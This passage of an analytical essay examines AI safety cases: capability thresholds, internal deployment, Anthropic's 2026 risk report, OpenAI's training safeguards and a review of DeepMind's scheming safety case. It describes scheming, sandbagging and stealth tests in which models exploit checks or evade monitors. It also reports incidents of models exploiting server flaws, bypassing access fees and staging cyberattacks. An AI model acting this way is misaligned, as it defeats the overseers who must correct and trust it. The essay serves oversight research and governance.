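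Developers cannot list novel attacks in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and a plan for taking the model offline. Harm could spread before the developer notices it, and companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If people can download the model, the developer cannot withdraw it effectively. The claim about novel attacks therefore depends on the developer keeping control of the model, which is a fact about the context. Feakins and colleagues criticise this branch for resting a claim directly on evidence without arguing why the evidence is enough. To make that argument, developers would have to show how quickly a new kind of attack could do damage and how quickly they could respond.

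Goemans and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

### Capability thresholds in 2026

Developers apply the same idea through safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for severe risks. Each framework lists a few kinds of harm and sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published policies, according to Anterola and colleagues. The main companies track three risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research.

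The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a later edition of the review that Dobbe criticised, describes many of these policies as "if-then" commitments. The company usually tests a model's abilities first, adds safeguards if the results call for them, and then analyses the remaining risk or writes a safety case. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case based on a model being below a threshold must also justify the threshold, by arguing that any model below it is safe enough to release.

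Companies word their thresholds very differently. The table paraphrases the cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026. Amazon's threshold comes from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

| Company and framework | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
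| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, version 2, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Amazon | The model gives a moderately skilled attacker material help, beyond what other public tools offer, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
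| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None |

Anthropic's previous version named cyberattacks as a possible category but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped it. The company does set out tiers of cyber risk in a separate compliance framework, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, which testers can check in a laboratory. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns the harm that would follow, which also depends on how well the targets defend themselves and who has access to the model. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's wording leaves the operating context out of the test, but that context still matters for justifying where the threshold is set.

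Amazon's phrase about other public tools makes the result depend on what rivals have released. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that went further. In that version, the company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Under either rule, the verdict on an unchanged model can change because of what other developers do. The same version of Anthropic's policy also required the company to make a "compelling case" that it had sufficiently mapped the threats and the ways attackers could carry them out.

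Expected harm also depends on how a model is released. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model the public can use through the company's servers. The factor is below 1 if only trusted customers have access. It can rise above 1 if the weights are published, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A model that stays within a limit on expected harm when offered to trusted customers could therefore exceed it if its weights were published. Anterola and colleagues describe the factors as their own illustrative estimates and say this part of their calculation has the weakest evidence.

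Their results for the other two risks show how much the method depends on knowing the pathways. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too weak to set a numerical limit. For automated AI research, they abandoned pathways because faster research could worsen many risks, and instead proposed measuring whether a new model speeds up AI progress.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also records that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed thresholds. Such a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of the harm in question and has to argue that its safeguards work. Developers also address threats other than misuse. Google DeepMind has written a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and Anthropic's risk reports cover dangers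 from the company's use of its own models.

### Everyday errors

A threat-model argument leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a medical scan or plotting a ship's course across a reef, which a model may make without ever coming near a threshold for catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues concede that safety cases may also need arguments about failures in high-risk settings and about the diffuse effects of widespread use. They focus on dangerous abilities because the companies' frameworks focus on them.

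One reply is that this is a sensible division of labour. A hospital or shipping company knows its own setting and can assess ordinary errors there, while the developer is best placed to look for an ability that would be dangerous everywhere. This works as long as the developer's claim is limited to such abilities. Goemans and colleagues respect this limit by placing their cyber claim inside a larger case that they do not attempt to write. They also note that individually acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable one.

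Deciding which harms are severe enough to count is harder. Clymer and colleagues suggest a threshold of thousands of deaths, and Buhl and colleagues suggest tens of thousands. Recent laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a system's pursuit of a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once it could cost billions of dollars, and who decides. The same fault might annoy the users of a shopping app but black out a city if the model ran a power grid, so a developer who sorts faults by severity has already made assumptions about where people will use the model.

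Safeguards against a catastrophe can also make everyday problems worse. Feakins and colleagues describe a developer that uses human feedback in training to reduce a model's output about weapons, and accepts that the model may become more sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. They add that sycophancy could amplify bias or cause psychological harm. A safety case limited to weapons would include the reduction in weapons output but leave out these added risks.

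### Threats and hazards

Khlaaf objects to borrowing threat modelling from computer security, where specialists use it to protect a system from its surroundings. Since the worry about AI mostly concerns what models do to the world, she recommends the methods of safety engineering, which protect the surroundings from the system and can include threats as one kind of hazard.

Khlaaf's objection is partly about terminology. In 2023 she was writing about practices such as paying outsiders to find flaws and scoring the threats they report. In the safety cases that followed, a threat model describes how an AI system could bring about harm, which is already the focus she wants. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think the term corresponds roughly to "hazardous event" in the international standards. But part of Khlaaf's objection still holds, because an analyst who starts by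 imagining an attacker will find the harms that attackers want but may miss unintended ones, such as a skin-cancer program failing to detect tumours on dark skin. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could use established hazard analyses to show that they have identified all the main areas of risk, which goes some way towards her position.

McDermid and colleagues concluded that the thresholds in an early version of Google DeepMind's framework are neither hazards nor failure modes. A hazard is a state of a system, such as a pump running at the wrong rate, whereas a threshold describes something a model could do if asked. A model that can acquire computing power and run more copies of itself might use that ability for a dangerous purpose or a harmless one, such as making pictures of cats. McDermid and colleagues would call the thresholds "particular risks", a term for failures with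 far-reaching consequences, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

Defenders of thresholds can accept the label, since companies use thresholds to decide when to do more work, and aircraft designers do study burst engines. But those designers can trace where the fragments would go because they have drawings of the aircraft, while a model's developer doesn't have designs for the products that other companies will build. McDermid and colleagues also doubt how strong an inability argument can be when nobody fully understands how the model works.

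They compare failure targets in traditional safety engineering, which may be one in a million operations or fewer, with the success rates of attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which reach tens of per cent in tests. They add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context of use. The two figures measure different things, since getting past the safeguards is only one phase of an attack. But a developer whose argument relies mainly on safeguards still has to explain why the remaining phases would stop an attacker who can retry as often as necessary.

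### Rebuilding the argument around hazardous events

Feakins and colleagues accept that developers should examine severe harms. Their main complaint is that developers and their allies argue only about deployment. They read the typical case as claiming that a model is safe because its developer tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test their engines, such as by checking what happens when a bird hits one, but an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests are only one step in the argument. Feakins and colleagues regard the focus on a deployment window as a symptom of this problem because it separates the decision to release a model from the decisions made while training it.

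The criticism is fairer to Clymer and colleagues than to Buhl and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues restrict themselves to deployment decisions, though they say others could adapt their framework to training decisions. Buhl and colleagues recommend starting the case when the developer plans the training run and updating it after release, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge.

How much it matters to omit a model's training history depends on the type of argument. If the model really cannot do something, its training history does not affect the conclusion, although knowing that the developer removed the relevant material from the training data would make the test results easier to believe. Training history matters much more for a trustworthiness argument, since a model that behaves well in tests may only have learned to recognise them.

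Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a sample case in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. The top-level goal is that a given AI system does not lead to a catastrophic impact in a given operational context. Below it are two hazardous events: output that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the developer has to show sufficient controls during development, during deployment and after release.

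For weapons, the developer might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the finished model to withhold any it still learned, check the identity of users who want fuller access, and monitor the model's outputs after release. For deceptive alignment, the controls include training the model so that its written reasoning more accurately reflects how it reaches its answers, using a second model to monitor the first, and studying whether the model can tell a test from real use. The evidence consists of placeholders, such as an "X%" fall in harmful output, so the case study shows how an argument could be structured but not that anyone could complete it.

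The rebuilt case is still a threat-model argument, since it starts from a catastrophe and works through a list of events that could cause it. Completeness remains a problem because the diagram has a place for stating confidence that the list is complete and relevant, but includes no evidence for that confidence. Feakins and colleagues add the history of the model and a space for the operational context. Their two examples of a context are public release through a company's servers and use in critical transport infrastructure, and nearly all the sample evidence would be the same for both. A transport operator would need to add its own hazardous events, such as a wrong signal to a train, which neither filtered training data nor identity checks would help prevent.

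## The developer's own use of its models as an operating context

A model's first users are usually the people who built it, but the engineers who insist on a context and the developers who scope by threat model mostly argue about products for people outside the company. Frontier AI companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Some models may never go on sale. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had a more powerful internal model and did not plan to release it.

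Researchers use "internal deployment" to mean a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. Some researchers want developers to argue separately that this use is safe.

### Why release comes too late

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published an early warning about developers' internal use of their own models in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps only internally, which would make these the systems that outside researchers understand least. Apollo was most worried that a misaligned model doing AI research could shape its successors until people lose control of them, or that a small group could use very capable models to gain power without anyone outside noticing. Apollo acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how companies organised internal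 use, so it could describe the context only in outline.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three differences between a company's internal use of a model and public use. The company may configure the model differently, for example without the restrictions placed on customers. It may give the model privileged access to its code, computers and security systems. And it may apply the model to high-stakes work, including research on the next generation of models. Internal use also lacks the outside scrutiny that often leads companies to fix problems in public use.

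A model asked to tidy up code in a public chat app returns text that the customer can use or ignore. Inside the developer, the same model may be able to edit the program that trains or monitors its successor. A flaw in that program, whether a mistake or sabotage, could carry over into the successor. If the flaw is in the testing software, the successor may pass its release tests because of it. A review that starts when the developer decides whether to sell the first model would miss these risks.

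An inability argument that held in every realistic setting would also cover the developer's internal use of its models, which would then not need a separate case. But this argument stops holding as models improve, and developers use their most capable models internally before those models are used anywhere else. Internal use is therefore where a developer will first have to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour, and both depend on the setting.

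### What a description would have to contain

Khlaaf complained that general-purpose models have too many applications for anyone to assess. A developer's own use of its models looks easier to assess, because one organisation employs the users, issues the permissions and keeps the logs. A usable description of this context would specify which teams use the model, for which tasks, with which permissions, under what oversight and for how long. The table gives such a description for an invented coding agent.

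| Item | Entry | Change that would reopen the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with the same filters that customers get | Staff switch to a new version or turn off a filter |
| Teams | 40 employees who maintain data-processing software | Contractors join the team |
| Tasks | Writing and testing data-processing code | Somebody uses the agent to write training code |
| Permissions | The agent can edit one code store and cannot reach the internet | An engineer connects it to another system |
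| Oversight | A person approves each change, software reviews the logs daily, and a named manager can shut the agent down | The agent produces more changes than people can read |
| Duration | 60 days | The period ends |

Software outside the model can enforce the permissions, much as a map can keep a robotaxi off freeways. Limiting tasks is more like keeping the robotaxi out of active work zones, because somebody has to notice that a request now involves training code.

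Actual internal use is much broader than this. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Chinese business press article *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (Lü, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, now writes the great majority of the code that the company merges into its production software. Some of that code may well run the permissions and monitoring that a safety case would rely on. If so, the developer cannot simply put the model on one side of the system boundary and the safeguards on the other.

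It can also be unclear who counts as internal, a problem that Google DeepMind's safety case shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 outside contractors used Anthropic's models under a software setting meant only for internal use. The setting switched off the filters that stop the models from giving out dangerous biological information. It also switched off logging, so the company's ordinary monitoring did not catch the gap for nearly a year, Lü adds, although a later review found no evidence of misuse. The description of the users as internal was wrong, and the oversight that should have exposed the error failed because the same setting controlled it.

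An internal task can also have effects far outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and these cases were far less serious than the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They still matter when describing the operating context, because the environment of an agent with internet access includes other people's servers.

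A developer has the authority to write and enforce such a table for its own use of its models, but no one has that authority for public use. Outsiders have a hard time finding out whether a developer has done so. US Representative Greg Casar asked which internal systems a compromised Anthropic model could reach, and his office later listed this among the questions that the company had not fully answered.

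### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic has published the fullest account of a developer's use of its own models. The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the period to July 15. Its longest argument concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions.

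That argument centres on Model 2 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, and covers the company's other models more briefly. Lü reports that Model 2 solved 62.8 per cent of 449 research and engineering problems from Anthropic's own work, and Mythos 5 solved 50.3 per cent. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would solve at least 85 per cent. Since Model 2 has no public users, almost all of its relevant operating context is inside the company.

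Anthropic makes eight main claims, which combine the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues described:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without people noticing.
2. Expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive, so that it affects the model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
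4. Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineers is low.

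The first claim is about inability, the next three are mostly about trustworthiness, and the fifth and sixth are about control. The seventh is the premise that the threat models are complete, which threat-model arguments always need.

Anthropic supports the third claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, its analysis of how it trained these particular models, and its assessment of their alignment. It rates the conclusion from each line as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" and the combined conclusion as "very unlikely". The stronger combined rating is sound if the lines of evidence fail for different reasons. Suppose a badly misaligned model would pass each of two checks one time in five. If the checks are independent, it would pass both one time in 25, but if both fail because the model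 recognises a test, the chance remains one in five.

The operating context comes in under the fifth claim, which Anthropic divides by where the harm starts and whether anyone can undo it.

| Source of harm | Kind of harm | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Reversible, apart from diffuse sandbagging | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Not specified | Diffuse sandbagging | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
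| Internal use | Irreversible | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| External use | Any | Catastrophe is unlikely compared with internal use, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it |

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. Diffuse sandbagging is presumably spread across many pieces of work, so that no single piece looks suspicious. Monitoring that reviews a model's actions afterwards can limit only reversible harm. To prevent irreversible harm, a safeguard has to stop the action before it takes effect. Anthropic describes measures of both types.

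Anthropic thus regards its own use as the more likely source of a catastrophe from misalignment, which reverses the usual assumption that danger begins with release. It is also more confident in its safeguards for internal use than in those for customers. But the claim about external use is partly a comparison, so it becomes weaker if the risk from internal use rises. The claim also covers all customers together, from a student using a chat window to a bank that lets the model work in its systems.

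Anthropic also describes a review before a model goes into internal use, which places a decision at the start of a period that a release decision would not cover. Reviewers can then draw on tests and training records but not on experience of the model doing real work for staff, so there is a good argument for approving a narrow set of uses first and widening it later.

The argument has four limitations. Anthropic might be underestimating the models' covert capabilities and how often they recognise tests. The models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. This last limitation bears most directly on context, because staff use the models for such varied work that no set of tests could reproduce it all.

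The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. The review might catch errors in reasoning, but it can add little assurance on the main question, since a misaligned Claude would have reason to approve the assessment.

Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, including three of its models carrying out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support a "very low" rating. It also rates the risk from automated research as "low", with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its warning level is AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI sped up the work. The company says it has not reached that level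 but is less confident about this than it was, partly because better models can no longer score noticeably higher on its best task-based tests.

The changed rating supports the method, because engineers are supposed to revise a safety case when new evidence undermines it. But nearly six months passed between the two main reports, and a model's whole period of internal use can be shorter than that. Anthropic partly filled the gap with a separate report on Mythos Preview, in which it examined specific routes to harm. One was a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model would keep running inside the company without authorisation.

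### Checking the claims from outside

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed how much Anthropic had disclosed, assuming it was not silently omitting the worst. Outside reviewers can check this only as far as the company lets them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company aims to have credible, independent parties review its risk reports.

METR has done several such reviews. The most instructive, from May 2026, covers the section of the February report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not establish it.

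Much of that evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that the argument considered only full automation of AI research. AI could substantially speed up that research well before fully automating it, and that could also contribute to a catastrophe.

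METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. The evidence that persuaded it appeared after Opus 4.6 went on sale, and included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Evidence from public use therefore supported a claim about risk that arises largely in internal use. Model 2 has no public users, so this kind of evidence is not available for it. The internal case for an unreleased model has to be stronger than the case for a released one, because there will be less outside evidence to support it.

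METR also depends on what Anthropic chooses to share. For its March review of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR received an unredacted copy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on more material, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The review of the August report's misalignment argument was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. A review based only on the report can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot confirm, for example, that the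 monitoring covers every team. The reviewers expect the terms of future reviews to differ because Anthropic has announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

### OpenAI's separate stages

OpenAI places the boundary at training, even earlier than internal use. Its models now learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. During this training, the model may write code and operate computers for long periods, so it can do damage before any employee uses it for work.

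OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already contained part of this idea. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are narrower. They apply to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is a model evading its oversight.

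In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The document covers technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of incidents.

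According to Bu's article in the Chinese financial press, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require the case to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model during the run. Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

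The dissent report is a way of finding defeaters. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. This plan resembles the maintenance rule in 15026-2 and partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint about the focus on deployment. But all the senior reviewers work for the company and presumably want the run to succeed. The guidelines call for giving auditors enough access to verify the argument, but OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

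OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the main safeguards for the three stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. After release, it protects against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The September guidelines would require an argument for only one of these stages.

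Dividing a model's life into these stages makes each context easier to describe. In a sandbox the model has few permissions and no real users, so the main question is whether it can get out. Once staff start giving it work, it needs real permissions, and the safety argument has to rest more on its behaviour and on monitoring. OpenAI's headings mention misuse only for the last stage, although Apollo's primer warned that insiders could misuse a model too. If employees use an early version while training continues, the stages overlap and the developer needs both arguments at once.

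The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar view about timing. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. AISI plans to help write best practice with developers and does not seek to impose requirements.

### Assessors inside the company

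In September 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a way to make reviews less dependent on documents. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers give independent evaluators access much like an employee's to their internal systems, staff and documentation. The heads of frontier AI companies had recently committed to hosting such assessments. GovAI argues that evaluators who test a model through an external interface before release cannot assess risks that depend on how the company uses and governs the model. It adds that embedded evaluators could see more under stronger security controls.

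GovAI wants the assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to them, and the models' alignment. The first two match the oversight and permissions entries in the table for the coding agent. An assessor would also have to find out which teams use a model and for what, since the contractor incident began with a mistake about who the users were.

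Apollo has worked out what embedded evaluators could check about scheming in particular. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently in order to continue safely:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by the model to undermine its developers' control.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
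- The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
- Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning.

The third claim has the advantage that a single attempt would refute it. But a developer can support it only with complete records, and Anthropic's logging failed for nearly a year for one group of users. The claim also cannot justify starting internal deployment, because there is no record yet. A company would need the other three claims to start and could then use the third to decide whether to continue.

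Embedded assessors who spend months inside a company, under terms it helped to write, may become reluctant to criticise it. GovAI treats the terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation as design questions for developers and evaluators to settle. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. Escalation matters most for a model like Mythos Preview, whose six or more weeks of internal use could begin and end between two quarterly reports.

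## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and its external review

In May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to do severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Outside reviewers examined the argument for three months and published their findings in April 2026. The researchers had described the threat in some detail but the setting hardly at all, so the dispute is a good test of whether an argument scoped by threat model still needs a description of the system and its surroundings.

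### Two abilities a schemer would need

The top-level claim of the safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) is that model X in deployment Y "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument assumes that the model has the wrong goals and examines what it could do in pursuit of them. The paper does not try to prove that the model has the goals its developers wanted, which would be much harder.

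In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google expects a scheming model to do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Google argues that the model would need two abilities for any of these. The first is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. The second is stealth, the ability to get round oversight as well as the most skilled humans could.

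Phuong and colleagues base the high bar for stealth on a comparison with employees. They reason that ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to succeed.

If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it, so DeepMind only has to show that one is missing. The deduction is valid, so its conclusion can be wrong only if severe harm does not require both abilities or the model has both.

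### The tests

DeepMind wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In a stealth test called "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model works as a customer support agent and must resolve as many tickets as possible. It can work faster by breaking the handling rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to understand and exploit those checks. Other stealth tests require it to cover its tracks after a subversive act, or to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor misses it.

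In "Max Tokens", one of the awareness tests, a configuration file limits how much text the model can produce at a time, and the task requires more. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing its own configuration.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tasks and did not reliably pass the awareness tests. Phuong and colleagues concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. Google later ran the tests on an early version of the model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, allowing 50 attempts. It reported that the model solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and judged these results broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models.

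### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped devise for building and examining assurance cases. It requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion.

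Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to keep the group from settling on one opinion too early. The team then checked the logic, listed defeaters, independently worked out possible routes to severe harm and assessed the test results. Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter developers' bias towards their own arguments.

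DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents, so they could establish that DeepMind had not published something, but not that the company had never written it down. METR, by contrast, had seen an unredacted report and other internal material from Anthropic.

### What DeepMind left undefined

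The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model X" meant the language model alone or the model together with its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. To proceed, they wrote their own description of a plausible internal system, with eleven components in four layers.

| Layer | Components | How it could matter to a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Human governance | The people who set tasks and those who review or stop the work | Reviewers may trust the model too much or have more output than they can read |
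| Orchestration | Scaffold, assembly of prompts and context, memory | It can reveal details of the deployment, carry them between sessions and join harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence |
| Inference | The language model | The model's own stealth and awareness |
| Control and execution | Access rules, gateway to tools, monitors, logs, incident response | Broad permissions extend what the model can do, and gaps in monitoring hide it |

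DeepMind's awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux system with files it could edit, and Google used a scaffold that prompted Gemini 3 Pro to plan and reflect. Barrett and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say at one point that DeepMind tested only the language model. But a scaffold written for a test may differ a good deal from the software that Google's engineers use, which DeepMind did not describe.

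The setting was equally unclear. Phuong and colleagues wrote of "internal deployment" without saying which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. The phrase could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and a large cloud business. The scope affects how strong the argument has to be. Car engineers decide how much rigour a part needs by combining the severity of the possible harm, people's exposure to it and the chance of controlling it. The reviewers assessed Gemini on the same three factors. They judged the severity high and the exposure substantial on either reading, though deployment across Google would create many more routes to harm. They considered the chance of controlling the harm uncertain, partly because DeepMind had said so little about oversight.

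DeepMind did not define severe harm in the safety case. In a separate paper, some of its researchers had described severe harm as consequential enough to affect humanity significantly, and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers used their own definition, a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but they did not tie this rough period of validity to anything measurable. The reviewers considered this a fundamental problem because the company is working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the argument depends on. An assistant is more useful if it understands its own situation, plans well and can tell what other people know. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary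 on a later model, Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in the area of AI research and misalignment but found the model too inconsistent to reach its threshold.

DeepMind could add the missing definition of harm in one sentence without changing its reasoning. The missing description of the system and its oversight is more serious because it affects the premise that a schemer needs both abilities.

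### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

That premise relies on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate by the firm Kovrr that the outage could cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

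In both incidents, someone had access to a channel through which a single change could go straight into live systems, and the ordinary checks on that channel failed. Neither required expert skill at covert sabotage.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike plausibly exceeds it. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's comparison is with people who try to sabotage their employers. The CrowdStrike accident still makes the premise look weaker, because checks that missed a fault nobody was hiding would probably have missed the same fault if somebody had planted it. The saboteur would have needed to know what the update would do, but that takes knowledge of software rather than skill at concealment. Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing, may be a closer parallel, because a trader there deliberately hid huge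 unauthorised positions from the bank.

How much stealth an agent needs to commit sabotage depends on how closely it is overseen. It might need extraordinary skill if an expert reads each of its changes with suspicion, and almost none if a tired engineer approves hundreds of them a day. The "top human-level" threshold therefore rests on assumptions about both the model and its overseers. Since DeepMind did not describe the overseers, nobody outside the company can check whether it set the threshold correctly.

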